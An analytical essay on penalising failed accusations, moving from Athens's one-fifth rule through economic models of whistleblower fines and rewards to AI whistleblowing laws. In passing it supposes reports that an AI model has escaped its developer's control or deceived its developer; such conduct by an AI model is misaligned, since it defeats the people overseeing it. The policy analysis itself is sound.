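The best evidence that the penalty had an effect comes from Aeschines' case against Ctesiphon over the honour for Demosthenes, which came to trial in 330 BC. Harris, in *Feuding or the Rule of Law?*, suggests that Aeschines had put off the trial for six years to see how Alexander the Great's campaign against Persia turned out. In his speech for the defence, Demosthenes pointed out that Aeschines could lose his right to bring charges. Aeschines then won less than a fifth of the votes.

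Contemporary sources do not mention Aeschines after his defeat. When other leading politicians attacked Demosthenes over a bribery scandal in 324 and 323 BC, Aeschines was not among them. Harris concludes that the defeat ended his career, and names four other men who seem to have left politics after incurring the penalty: Tisis, Euctemon, Lycinus and Diondas. For Harris, these cases show that the penalty was "rather effective".

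The case of Aeschines is partly persuasive. He had been prominent for years, so his silence needs an explanation. But the ban took away only his right to prosecute, so he could still have spoken in the Assembly. It might not have kept him out of the bribery trials either, because the city chose the prosecutors for those, and the rule seems to have applied only to volunteers. The humiliation of losing so badly to his greatest rival may have done more to silence him than the ban.

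The other four are weaker evidence. Lycinus prosecuted the politician Philocrates over an allegedly illegal decree, lost badly, and never appears again. But Kucharski names nine other public prosecutors who are also known from only one lawsuit, and none of them is on Harris's list of penalised men. Demosthenes reports Euctemon's loss of rights but, in the same speech, names him among the people protecting Demosthenes' enemy Meidias, so Euctemon had apparently not withdrawn far from public life.

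Harris's list also has a selection problem. It leaves out Androtion, whose reported defeat Harris doubts partly because Androtion went on prosecuting. If historians reject reports of penalties against men who kept prosecuting, the men left on the list will be those who disappeared.

Even if Harris is right about all five, he has shown only that the penalty removed some accusers after they had lost, not that it discouraged other people from prosecuting. It did not discourage Aeschines, an experienced politician who knew the rule and had six years to think about it.

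### Ways round the penalty

A blackmailer could make money without taking his case to a vote. According to Epichares, Theocrines took 200 drachmas to drop one case and offered to drop his case against Epichares's father for 1,000. The father couldn't pay, and after the trial he was fined sixty times as much. A defendant who expected a fine of that size if he lost would have done better to pay Theocrines if he thought his chance of losing was above one in sixty, whether or not he was guilty.

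The one-fifth rule did give the victim some bargaining power. If he was confident that four-fifths of the jurors would side with him, he could refuse to pay, and the blackmailer had to back down or risk the fine. But an ordinary citizen facing a practised speaker could rarely be that confident.

An accuser could also arrange for someone else to bear the cost. The best-known example is the 1,000 drachmas that Callias allegedly paid Cephisius to prosecute Andocides. Andocides wanted to marry his cousin after her father, Epilycus, died, and Callias put in a rival claim in his son's name. When Andocides would not give up his claim, Callias told three friends that he was ready to have Cephisius settle. Andocides refused and told them to go ahead with the prosecution.

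We have only Andocides's word that Cephisius was paid 1,000 drachmas, the same amount as the fine. Nobody says the payment was meant as insurance, and the match may be a coincidence, since 1,000 is a round number. But the money would still have covered the fine, so Cephisius could lose by any margin and be no poorer than before.

Christ, in *Response to Edward M. Harris*, describes two similar arrangements. A prosecutor could agree in advance to split any fine with others who wanted the case brought. Or the real accuser could hire a man to bring the suit as the named prosecutor, then speak in support at the trial. If they lost badly, only the hired man lost his right to prosecute, which would matter little to him if he never expected to bring another case.

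Rich men had less need of such schemes. A prosecutor could ruin his enemy with just over half the votes, and was fined only if he won less than a fifth of them. Christ thinks many accusers would have liked those odds, especially against someone unpopular. He regards the Athenian measures as moderate, and believes the Athenians preferred to let juries hear doubtful cases rather than keep accusers out of court.

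Harris replies that the penalty was severe by the standards of eighteenth-century English law, under which a prosecutor who lost badly owed nothing for the defeat itself. That is true, but it doesn't answer Christ's point, because even a severe penalty will not deter someone who expects to avoid it or has found somebody else to pay.

### What politicians learned from the votes

Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren (2017), in *Making Direct Democracy Work*, go further and argue that politicians with enough support ran almost no risk. They studied the prosecution for proposing an illegal decree, which Aeschines used against Ctesiphon. By the later fourth century an accuser could use it against almost any decree of the Assembly, even a merely unwise one.

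Historians know of 35 such cases between 403 and 322 BC. Hansen guessed that the courts heard about one a month, which would make roughly 800 over the whole period. He also estimated that at most about twenty politicians were active at a time. If these guesses are roughly right, the fine and the ban did not make this kind of prosecution rare.

Of the 35 known cases, 18 were about decrees that honoured somebody or granted citizenship, and only four were about war or foreign policy. Lyttkens and colleagues suggest that politicians risked a fine and a ban over another man's golden crown because the vote showed both sides how much support they had. In their account, most jurors did not care who received a crown, so they voted for the politician they preferred.

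This information was useful because the city drew its juries from the same pool of 6,000 men for a whole year. In the Assembly citizens voted by show of hands and officials only estimated the majority, but in court the officials counted secret ballots. Lyttkens and colleagues worked out how closely a random jury of 501 would reflect the pool:

| Share of the 6,000 who support a politician | His chance of a majority among 501 jurors |
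|---|---|
| 40% | About 1 in 900,000 |
| 51% | 68% |
| 60% | Almost certain |

A politician who had watched a few trials would therefore have a good idea of whether he could win the next one. If most of the pool supported him, his chance of getting less than a fifth of the votes was negligible. Even if only a quarter did, he would, on the same assumptions, fall below that threshold in fewer than one trial in a hundred.

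The calculation is sound, but it assumes that jurors had made up their minds before they heard the speeches. Aeschines and Lycinus both lost badly in this kind of suit, and Aeschines misjudged his support by a wide margin despite his experience. Two such defeats among so few known cases suggest that the risk was real, although ancient writers were more likely to mention a spectacular defeat than an ordinary one.

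The emphasis on honours may not need a special explanation either. Lyttkens and colleagues report that honours and grants of citizenship made up 54% of the 666 Assembly decrees whose content we know and 51% of the known prosecutions, so accusers seem to have attacked them about as often as one would expect by chance. They warn against comparing the two figures closely, because most of the decrees survive as inscriptions while the prosecutions come almost entirely from literature. People who received honours also had a good reason to have them carved in stone. Still, with evidence this uneven, it is hard to be sure that accusers targeted honours unusually often.

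If the theory is right that jurors voted largely on reputation, a popular politician could expect to meet the threshold even with a spiteful case, while an unpopular man with an honest case risked falling short.

### The cases nobody brought

To measure deterrence, we would need to know how many people considered prosecuting and decided against it because of the penalty. These people left no speeches or verdicts, so we cannot count the blackmailers who gave up their trade or the honest citizens who kept quiet about corrupt officials. Historians do not even know what share of prosecutors incurred the penalty because, as Christ points out, nobody knows how often juries gave an accuser less than a fifth of their votes. We also have no figures from before the rule existed to compare with later ones.

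The nearest thing to a comparison is with procedures that exempted accusers from the penalty, as impeachment did at least until the 330s. Kucharski describes impeachment as more open to abuse than the other main political prosecutions, as one would expect if the fine deterred accusers elsewhere. But he connects this with the wide range of offences that impeachment covered, which could explain the abuse on its own.

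People who prosecuted on behalf of orphans were exempt from the penalty, yet Kucharski finds very few cases in which an outsider did so. This suggests that fear of the penalty was not mainly what kept public-spirited citizens out of court. Evidently they had other reasons, such as the trouble of a trial and the enemies it would make. Theocrines was one of the few outsiders who came forward for an orphan, and if Epichares is to be believed, he dropped that case for 200 drachmas.

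## The case for penalising reports that fail

An accusation takes other people's time and money, because the accused has to answer it and officials have to look into it. If it turns out to be baseless, it seems fair that the accuser should bear some of that burden. This is the reasoning behind the one-fifth rule, though nobody can show how many bad prosecutions the rule prevented.

A penalty is outcome-based if a report's failure triggers it, regardless of what the reporter knew or intended. No AI law or bill appears to propose a fine of this kind. The closest provision is in the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that would pay people for reporting AI chip smuggling. The provision would let officials refuse further reports from anyone who had already submitted several that were not credible. This resembles the Athenian ban on prosecuting, but without the 1,000-drachma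 fine. Anyone who wants to fine people for failed AI reports therefore has to argue from the Athenian example and from economic theory.

### Why not ask about motive?

If a start-up reports a competitor's model just before the model's launch, an authority that wants to punish the start-up for lying has to prove it knew the report was false. The start-up will say it was worried about safety, and its emails may contain nothing to contradict this. With an outcome-based penalty, the authority doesn't have to prove what the start-up knew. Officials already have to decide whether the reported incident happened, and the penalty follows from that decision, as it followed from the vote count in Athens.

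This also spares honest reporters an unpleasant inquiry. An investigation into bad faith means questions about grudges, job applications and private messages, and a company whose own engineer has reported it would be glad to supply the material. If only the outcome counts, the engineer's motives don't matter. (They are often mixed. Epichares wanted revenge on Theocrines, which doesn't mean that his charges were false.)

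A penalty for failure also gives people a reason to check their facts. A penalty for deliberate lying gives them no such reason and can even discourage checking, because someone who never looks at the logs can't be shown to have known what was in them. If failed reports were penalised, an engineer who could check a suspicion in an afternoon would do so before reporting it. The penalty therefore discourages careless reports as well as strategic ones, both of which make well-founded reports harder to pick out.

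The argument applies only to people who choose to report, not to developers that the law requires to report, just as prosecutors whom Athens appointed seem to have been exempt from the one-fifth rule.

The obvious objection to fining failed reports is that honest ones fail too. Whether a fine can stop false reports without stopping true ones depends on how often each kind fails and what the people who file them stand to gain or lose. Economists have worked this out for whistleblowers and people who bring lawsuits.

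### Rewards, fines and mistaken verdicts

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, model an employee who sees whether a firm has broken the law and then decides whether to report the firm. The employee cares only about money. An employee who reports receives a reward, R, if the court convicts the firm and pays a sanction, f, if the court acquits it. The economists describe f as a punishment for fabricating information, but in this first version of the model the employee pays it whenever a report fails, so it works as an outcome-based penalty.

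The court sometimes gets it wrong. Call n the chance that it acquits a guilty firm, so that a true report fails, and p the chance that it convicts an innocent one, so that a false report succeeds. The model assumes that both are below one-half. The employee then gains by filing

- a true report if (1 − n)R − nf > 0, which is the same as (1 − n)/n > f/R;
- a false report if pR − (1 − p)f > 0, which is the same as p/(1 − p) > f/R.

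The fractions (1 − n)/n and p/(1 − p) are the odds that a true report and a false one will succeed. The employee files true reports and no false ones when the ratio of the fine to the reward lies between them:

p/(1 − p) ≤ f/R < (1 − n)/n

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of true reports fail, 10% of false ones succeed, the reward is $100,000 and the fine for a failed report is f. A true report then earns an average of $60,000 in rewards and costs an average of 0.4f in fines. A false one earns $10,000 and costs 0.9f. A fine of more than about $11,111 but less than $150,000 therefore makes false reports unprofitable while leaving true ones worth filing.

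In this version of the model, a fine equal to the reward always leads the employee to make only true reports. The court is right more than half the time, so a true report is likely to succeed and a false one is likely to fail. When the fine equals the reward, the employee therefore expects to gain only from a true report. If the fine is too low relative to the reward, the employee reports every firm, and if it is too high, the employee reports none.

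In the model, false reports waste officials' time and also weaken a firm's incentive to obey the law. Suppose a convicted firm pays $1 million. If employees report only guilty firms, breaking the law costs a firm $600,000 on average and obeying it costs nothing. If employees report every firm, an innocent firm still expects to lose $100,000 to mistaken convictions, so obeying the law saves it only $500,000. If the fine for failed reports is so high that employees never report, obeying the law saves a firm nothing, which is why Buccirossi and colleagues treat an excessive fine as the worst outcome.

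The employee in the model knows for certain whether the firm is guilty, but the engineer with the odd logs is unsure. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real. With the same error rates, the report has a 25% chance of succeeding: 18% because the danger is real and the authority recognises it, and 7% because the authority wrongly upholds a mistaken report. The engineer would then expect to lose money by reporting if the fine were more than a third of the reward. A fine equal to the reward, the safe choice in the original model, would therefore deter the engineer from reporting, even though an authority would very much want to hear about a 30% chance that an AI model has escaped its developer's control.

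The result also depends on accurate verdicts. Raising the standard of proof doesn't help by itself, because it makes both true and false reports fail more often. Buccirossi and colleagues find that better accuracy, which reduces both kinds of error, is the only change that improves matters without a drawback. They warn against such schemes where courts are unreliable. An AI authority may well be unreliable in its first years, when it has few precedents for deciding whether a model has deceived its developer.

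### Retaliation, and reporters who receive no reward

Whistleblowers also suffer in ways that no court can fully prevent, such as missed promotions or a quiet blacklisting across the industry. The model adds this as a cost, P, which the employee pays whether the report succeeds or fails. A true report is now worth filing only if

(1 − n)R − nf − P > 0, or (1 − n)/n > (f + P)/(R − P)

For a false report, p/(1 − p) replaces the odds on the left. With the same invented error rates and a reward of $100,000, the range of fines that separates true reports from false ones shrinks as retaliation gets worse:

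| Cost of retaliation | Fines that stop false reports but not true ones |
|---|---|
| None | $11,111 to just under $150,000 |
| $20,000 | Anything below $100,000, including no fine |
| $50,000 | Anything below $25,000, including no fine |
| $60,000 or more | None, because even true reports no longer pay |

Each extra dollar of retaliation lowers the largest fine an honest employee will risk by $2.50, because the employee suffers retaliation every time but pays the fine only 40% of the time. The smallest fine needed to stop a dishonest employee falls by only about $1.11 for each extra dollar, until it reaches zero.

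To bring honest employees back, the authority has to raise the reward, but a higher reward also tempts dishonest ones and may then require a larger fine. The reward should equal the fine plus twice the cost of retaliation, which replaces the rule that a fine equal to the reward always works. If retaliation costs $50,000 and the fine is $50,000, the reward should be $150,000.

The second row of the table weakens the case for fining insiders. Once retaliation costs an employee $20,000, a false report loses money even without a fine. Retaliation by employers therefore already deters false reports, but it also punishes honest employees. A competitor has no job to lose at the company it reports, so its P is close to zero. The model supports fining rivals more strongly than fining employees.

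The AI laws in force pay reporters nothing, so R is zero. The payoff from a true report is then −nf − P, which is negative for any fine above zero, however strong the evidence. In the model, an employee who acts for gain alone will never report, even with no fine and no retaliation, because there is nothing to gain by reporting.

People do report without rewards. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity in OpenAI, so money was not his only concern. The model can allow for this if R includes the value that an honest person places on stopping a danger. But an authority that adds a fine without offering a reward is then relying on reporters to care enough about stopping the danger to risk the fine, and it can't know how much they care.

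Later in their paper, Buccirossi and colleagues make the model more realistic by adding a second court. When the first court acquits the firm, the second decides whether the employee fabricated the report, and only employees it convicts pay the fine f. Suppose the second court wrongly convicts 5% of honest employees and acquits 40% of fabricators. Without retaliation, and with the same $100,000 reward, any fine from $18,519 to just under $3 million separates true reports from false ones. With only one court, the upper limit was $150,000.

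So the fuller model supports a dishonesty-based penalty, which requires proof of bad faith, and it would be a mistake to cite the paper in favour of fining everyone whose report fails. Defenders of the outcome-based fine can reply that the model assumes a second trial follows every acquittal, at no cost and without anyone having to decide to bring it. In reality, an authority with a small staff might never bring one, and the penalty would then deter nobody.

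### How badly the report failed

The Athenians had no second trial, but they fined only prosecutors who lost by a wide margin. In *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, Bebchuk and Chang (1994) explain why the margin of defeat can be a better test than defeat alone. They were writing about who should pay legal fees in American lawsuits, but their reasoning also applies to reports.

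In their model, the plaintiff estimates the strength of the case before suing, and the court estimates it after the trial. The court's estimate equals the plaintiff's plus a random error. A plaintiff who thought the case was good can lose narrowly because of a small error, but will lose badly only if the error is large, which is rarer. Someone who loses by a wide margin is therefore less likely to have believed in the case than someone who loses by a narrow one.

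Suppose a court scores cases out of 100, a plaintiff needs more than 50 to win, and the plaintiff's own estimate is never more than 20 points from the court's score. A plaintiff whose case scores 45 may have thought it was worth 60, but one whose case scores 25 can't have thought it was worth more than 45, and so must have thought it deserved to lose. A penalty for scores below 30 would therefore never fall on anyone who sincerely believed their case should win.

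The safe line depends on how far the plaintiff's and the court's estimates can differ. Bebchuk and Chang show that the same analysis works if the plaintiff also sees the case imperfectly, because the plaintiff's error can be combined with the court's. But a bigger combined error means an honest person can lose more heavily. If the estimates could differ by 45 points, someone who believed their case was worth 60 might end up with a score of 15. An engineer who has seen a few lines of a log is in that position more often than a plaintiff who was present at the car crash.

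Why not charge every loser and keep the rule simple? Take a lawsuit worth $100,000 in which each side spends $40,000 on lawyers. (The figures are invented, but the method is Bebchuk and Chang's.) A plaintiff whose case is exactly on the borderline wins half the time:

- If each side pays its own lawyers, the plaintiff expects to win $50,000 and spend $40,000. Suing is worth $10,000, so some people with weaker cases will sue as well.
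- If a losing plaintiff must also pay the defendant's lawyers, suing costs another $20,000 on average. The borderline case now loses $10,000, and so do some cases that deserve to win.
- If only the worse half of those defeats brings the extra charge, it costs $10,000 on average. The borderline case is worth exactly nothing, so people sue when they think they have a better case than that and otherwise stay at home.

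The last of these is a margin rule, which penalises based on outcome but only when the failure is wide. Unlike in the Athenian version, the margin varies with the money at stake.

Legal costs cannot deter everybody. If the lawsuit in the example were worth $1 million, a borderline plaintiff would expect to win $500,000, and would pay only $80,000 even if certain to be charged for both sides' lawyers. Bebchuk and Chang conclude that courts need additional penalties in such cases. In AI, a false report against a competitor could likewise be worth far more than the cost of investigating it.

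They also point to Rule 11 of the American federal courts, a margin rule in actual use. It requires whoever signs a claim to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that the claim has a basis in fact and law. Judges can sanction people who file hopeless claims, and for years the most common sanction was an order to pay the other side's costs. Critics complained that disputes over sanctions had become a costly form of litigation, and a 1993 amendment was meant to make such orders the exception. The Athenians avoided that problem because officials were already counting the votes. An AI authority has no vote to count, and would need another measure of how badly a report had failed.

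Two further points in the paper favour treating AI reporters leniently. First, the same rule deters people more if they dislike risk or have little money, because uncertainty weighs more heavily on them. Bebchuk and Chang suggest that courts might go easier on poorer plaintiffs. Second, they accept that society may want some cases that will probably fail, because the public benefits when one succeeds. A warning about a catastrophic risk is surely such a case. Their method can be adjusted to penalise only people who thought their chance of being right was very small.

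### An illustration: the rival and the insider

The two kinds of reporter can now be put side by side. The figures that follow are an illustration, not estimates.

A rival company would gain $100,000 from filing a false report, whether or not the report succeeds, because the inquiry alone would delay a competitor's launch. An honest insider at the competitor has seen something alarming and would report it without a reward, but only if the expected penalty is no more than $20,000. As before, 90% of false reports and 40% of true ones fail.

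Suppose first that the authority fines every failed report. The rival pays nine times out of ten, so the fine must exceed $111,111 for the expected penalty to outweigh the $100,000 gain. The insider pays four times out of ten, so any fine above $50,000 keeps them silent. A fine large enough to stop the rival is therefore more than twice what it takes to silence the insider.

Now suppose that the authority fines only reports that fail by a wide margin, and that this catches 60% of false reports and 5% of true ones. The rival escapes more often, so the fine must be larger to deter the rival, above $166,667. But the insider is now so unlikely to be fined that they can tolerate any fine up to $400,000. A fine between those two figures stops the rival but not the insider.

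The result changes again if the rival stands to gain $500,000, because the fine would then have to exceed $833,333, more than twice what the insider will risk.

| Rule and rival's gain | Fine needed to stop the rival | Largest fine the insider will risk | Does any fine separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure, $100,000 | Above $111,111 | $50,000 | No |
| Wide failures only, $100,000 | Above $166,667 | $400,000 | Yes |
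| Wide failures only, $500,000 | Above $833,333 | $400,000 | No |

Whether a fine can deter the rival without deterring the insider depends on two ratios. The first is the rival's gain divided by the penalty the insider will tolerate, which is 5 in the first two rows of the table and 25 in the last. The second is the share of false reports fined divided by the share of true reports fined, which is 2.25 if every failure is fined and 12 under the margin rule, which fines only wide failures. A fine can work only if the first ratio is smaller than the second. At these rates, the margin rule stops working once the rival's gain reaches $240,000.

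That isn't much money for a company whose main competitor has had to postpone a product. A greedier rival would close the gap, and so would a more timid insider. If the insider would accept an expected penalty of only $5,000, no fine would work even against a gain of $100,000.

A wide failure is much stronger evidence that a report is false. Suppose one report in five is false. At the same catch rates, only 36% of all failed reports would be false, so a fine on every failure would mostly hit people who were telling the truth. Of the reports that fail by a wide margin, 75% would be false. Fining only those would be a great improvement, but a quarter of the people fined would still be honest, which is uncomfortably high.

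The average cost of a fine can also understate how much it deters an individual. A 5% risk of a $200,000 fine costs $10,000 on average, well within what the insider will bear, but few employees could pay $200,000, and some would not take that risk however small it was. The rival could treat the fine as a business expense. It could also hire someone else to file, as Callias allegedly hired Cephisius, or file anonymously. The form that California's law prescribes doesn't require a name, so the authority would have to start requiring names before it could fine anybody.

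A reward can reopen the gap between the fine that deters the rival and the fine that deters the insider. If the rival gains $500,000 but the authority pays $40,000 for each successful report, the insider expects an extra $24,000 and will risk a fine of up to $880,000. Deterring the rival now takes a fine above $840,000, slightly more than before, because one false report in ten succeeds and earns the reward too. Any fine between the two amounts would in theory deter the rival but not the insider. However, a legislature seems unlikely to impose such a fine on an engineer, and the reward would have to be larger to leave any room for error in the estimates.

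### Where AI reporting might pay rewards

Fining people whose reports fail makes most sense where successful reporters receive large sums. Such rewards attract dishonest people, which makes the fine more useful, and they compensate honest people for the risk of being fined.

The chip-smuggling bill offers bounties, unlike the state AI laws. It would amend American export-control law so that anyone whose original information led to a fine could receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), a House version would pay only where the enforcement action exceeded $1 million. Both versions cover only the illegal export of chips and other controlled goods, not dangerous behaviour by AI models.

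Rewards for informants could be very large. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, notes that several reported smuggling cases in 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each, and that civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction. An informant in such a case might have earned tens of millions of dollars. Grunewald puts the possible reward at more than $150 million for an insider who had exposed the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's production of chips for Huawei, even if half the chips had already been made.

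Suppose a smuggler would pay a fine of $100 million, so that the smallest reward for a successful report is $10 million. A false accuser with a 1% chance of success expects to make $100,000, so a fine of just over $101,000 for a failed report would remove the financial incentive. The same fine would barely affect an honest insider with a 60% chance of success, who would pay about $40,000 on average against an expected reward of $6 million. An ordinary fine can therefore deter the false accuser without relying on the insider's conscience or needing a margin rule.

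The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would receive the reports, also has little staff time to spend on bad ones. When Grunewald wrote in June 2025, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A few invented tips about warehouses in Malaysia could waste much of that officer's year.

Even this favourable case is open to doubt. The reward is a share of the money collected, and many smugglers are small foreign resellers from whom the United States may collect nothing. An insider could therefore prove a report and still receive no reward. False reports may also be less of a problem than the size of the rewards suggests. Buccirossi and colleagues write that they have not been a major problem for several American reward programmes, although some of the evidence comes from the agencies that run them. Those programmes don't fine people merely for being wrong.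 The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose scheme was the model for the chip bill, makes informants swear that their information is true and, according to Grunewald, bans those who file frivolous reports.

A fine for failure could also help guilty companies buy silence. In an extension of their model, Buccirossi and colleagues let the employee approach the firm first and accept a payment for not reporting. If 60% of true reports succeed, a guilty firm would pay the employee up to 60% of the fine that a conviction would bring. The employee's expected reward for reporting, even at the maximum rate of 30%, is only 18% of that fine, so any payment between those two amounts would leave both sides better off. A penalty for failed reports would lead the employee to accept an even smaller payment. The risk of such deals is one reason the economists oppose making employees report internally before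 they can claim a reward.

The bill before the U.S. Congress mostly follows the SEC's rules. Informants could receive an award only for information they gave under penalty of perjury, and they would lose protection against retaliation only if they knew that what they reported was false. The bill's ban on repeat offenders also resembles the SEC's. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. They could bar anyone who had sent in "multiple" reports that were not credible, without having to show that the person had acted in bad faith.

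This works rather like a margin rule. If a report is credible enough to investigate, it doesn't count against its author, even if officials never prove it. Only reports that fail that first test count, and it takes more than one to trigger the ban. The ban is easy to evade, though, because the bill also allows anonymous reports. Officials may require a name before they pay an award, but a competitor who only wants to start an investigation can stay anonymous and keep filing.

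## The case for penalising only proven dishonesty

Under the chip-smuggling bill, an informant who lied on oath could face prosecution for perjury, but one who made an honest mistake would owe nothing. Most modern whistleblower law is similar. It protects people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong, and punishes only those who lied or acted in bad faith.

A penalty for proven dishonesty doesn't apply to an engineer who reports odd logs in good faith. It does apply to a start-up that invents a danger to delay a rival's launch, if someone can prove that the start-up made it up.

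### Why excuse an honest mistake?

An insider often sees only a fragment of what happened. An engineer can't demand another department's records or question the people who built the logging tool, but a regulator can. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires the reporter to have reasonable grounds to believe the information at the time of reporting, and the authority then has to assess whether it is accurate. Later findings don't make the original belief unreasonable.

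Many warnings about AI are warnings about risk, and someone can be right about a risk even if nothing goes wrong. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that several American laws already protect people who report dangers that break no law. Protection under these laws depends on how serious and how likely the danger is. A federal civil servant must reasonably believe that the disclosure is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and a railway worker must report a hazard in good faith, but neither has to wait for an accident.

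Suppose an engineer correctly estimates that a model has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and reports it. Seven times out of ten there will be no disaster, and a penalty for failed reports might then fall on the engineer even though the warning was accurate.

A penalty that rarely falls on honest people can also be much larger without deterring them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the authority proves dishonesty in 5% of false reports and wrongly finds it in 0.1% of true ones. The rival who gains $100,000 from a false report would be fined one time in twenty, so the fine must exceed $2 million to deter him. The insider who will risk an expected penalty of up to $20,000 would be fined one time in a thousand, so she would still report if the fine were as high as $20 million. At these rates, some fine will deter the rival but not the insider until the rival's gain reaches $1 million,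 compared with $240,000 under the margin rule.

Few employees could pay a $2 million penalty, so it would deter a dishonest employee with modest savings little more than a much smaller penalty would. This may be one reason laws against lying to officials rely on prison.

Finally, an accuser found to have been dishonest can fairly be made to compensate the person they accused. The directive requires EU countries to provide for such compensation. In Athens an acquitted man got nothing, because the whole fine went to the city.

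### The European rule

Article 23(2) of the European Union's directive requires every member country to penalise people who knowingly report or publish false information. A country may treat whistleblowers more generously than the directive requires, but it can't drop this penalty.

The rule neither punishes nor protects people who sincerely but unreasonably believe what they report. For example, an employee might report that a thief has copied a model's weights when the only evidence is that a colleague looked nervous. The employee sincerely believes the report, so Article 23(2) does not apply. But the belief is unreasonable, so the directive doesn't protect the employee either, and the company may be free to dismiss them or sue them for defamation.

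Motive makes no difference to either test. An employee who loathes the chief executive is still protected if the evidence is reasonable, and making evidence up breaks the rule even when it's done out of concern for safety. This partly answers the complaint that a dishonesty-based penalty forces investigators to examine an employee's grudges. The company's lawyers will surely bring up any grudge, but investigators have to establish what the employee knew, and a grudge doesn't prove that.

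Each country sets its own penalty. Romania punishes knowingly false reporting with an administrative fine, according to EthicsPortal's *EU whistleblower directive penalties by country*. For comparison, the fine for obstructing a report under the same law is at most 20,000 lei, or about €4,000. Ireland makes knowingly false reporting a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. The Irish penalty is much more frightening but also harder to impose, since a prosecutor has to convince a criminal court that the reporter knew the report was false.

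The AI Act extends the directive to AI insiders, but not to everyone who might file a false report. A "reporting person" is an individual who obtained the information through work, so Article 23(2) would not normally apply to a member of the public or to a start-up that invented a story about a competitor. Engineers, who already risk their careers by reporting, could therefore face a penalty that rival companies usually would not, even though those companies risk much less.

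Nobody has to count how often European countries impose penalties for false reports. Article 27 requires governments to send the European Commission annual figures only on reports received, investigations and their outcomes, and money lost and recovered, and only if they hold those figures centrally.

### A fee of up to $1,000

The American rule most likely to apply to AI insiders comes from aviation. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, reproduces the text on its website under the title *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. A mechanic who loses a job after reporting a safety violation can complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary rejects the complaint and finds it frivolous or in bad faith, the mechanic may have to pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees.

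This penalty applies to the complaint about retaliation, not to the original safety report. A mechanic who mistakenly reports a scratch as a crack, or even invents a crack, owes no penalty unless they then make a baseless claim of retaliation.

According to the FAA, the aviation law covers only people who work for airlines, aircraft and component manufacturers, and their contractors. But Congress borrowed its procedure for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders. The regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, let a judge award the fee if the employer asks for it.

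Senator Grassley's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would apply the procedure more widely to AI companies. The bill sets no penalty for whistleblowers itself, but complaints to the Secretary of Labor would follow the aviation law's rules, which include the $1,000 fee. An employee who had waited 180 days without a final decision could usually sue in federal court instead, where the bill does not provide for the employer's fees.

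The number happens to match the Athenian fine, but the burden doesn't. An engineer on $260,000 a year earns $1,000 in a working day.

Even this small sum seems to be hard to win. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2013) describes six cases between 2004 and 2011 in which an employer asked for it. The employer lost every time, sometimes on generous grounds:

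- One employee had complained under this law, which is about financial fraud, that a water authority was releasing sludge. The judge thought the complaint "bordered on frivolous" but refused the fee, mainly because the law was new and its limits were uncertain.
- Another complained 1,024 days after losing her job, long after the deadline. The review board saw some merit in the employer's request but would not call the complaint baseless, because she had no lawyer.
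- A third worked for a company that was not listed, and her employer alleged that she knew it. The judge found no bad faith and wrote that she had tried to expand the law "most creatively".

In two of the other cases, the judge accepted that the employee was sincere, even though the complaint was weak. The digest covers only a selection of decisions, so it can't give a reliable rate of refusal. But a federal court in Maryland did impose an attorney-fee sanction in 2010, in a case against Home Depot, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*.

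### Whistleblowers who sue for the government

The closest American equivalent to the Athenian public suit is an action under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. A private person, often an employee, sues on the government's behalf and receives a share of the money if the case succeeds. The government can take over the case, and if it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone.

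A whistleblower who continues a case after the government declines to join it, and then loses, may have to pay the defendant's reasonable legal fees and expenses, with no fixed limit. Healthcare Law Insights' *Federal Judge Orders Whistleblower Who Filed a Frivolous Qui Tam to Pay* (2024) quotes the test, which requires the court to find that the claim was "clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious, or brought primarily for purposes of harassment". A whistleblower who drops the case when the government declines will usually avoid this risk, much as an Athenian could often withdraw a charge before trial.

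This penalty covers more than dishonesty. Harassment depends on motive, but a sincere person can bring a frivolous claim. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that fees can be awarded for objectively frivolous claims, whatever the plaintiff intended, according to Duane Morris' *Fees and Costs Awarded to False Claims Act Defendant*. FindLaw's *Labor & Employment Update* (1999) describes a similar Supreme Court ruling from 1978 on employment discrimination suits. "Frivolous" in the aviation law may well be open to the same reading. These rules therefore combine a penalty for dishonesty with a margin rule, under which a judge decides whether the claim failed badly enough to be penalised.

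A defendant must meet a strict test to recover legal fees from a whistleblower whose suit fails. The Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states, calls its test for a clearly frivolous suit "stringent". Arnold & Porter's *When the Whistle Blows Back* (2025) describes a case about laboratory testing in which the court reserved fee awards for "rare and special circumstances" and required the defendant to show that the whistleblower had misused the right to sue.

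Thomas Ubl's case shows that a whistleblower can lose badly without meeting the test. He accused his former employer, IIF Data Solutions, of misrepresenting its prices to obtain a government contract and of overcharging for under-qualified staff. A jury rejected all his claims, and the trial court ordered him to pay more than $500,000 in fees, according to Mondaq (2011). The appeals court cancelled the order. It accepted that Ubl deserved to lose but not that his suit was clearly frivolous, according to its opinion in Justia's *Thomas Ubl v. IIF Data Solutions* (2011). Federal civil juries normally have to be unanimous, so in Athenian terms he had won no votes, and Athens would have fined him.

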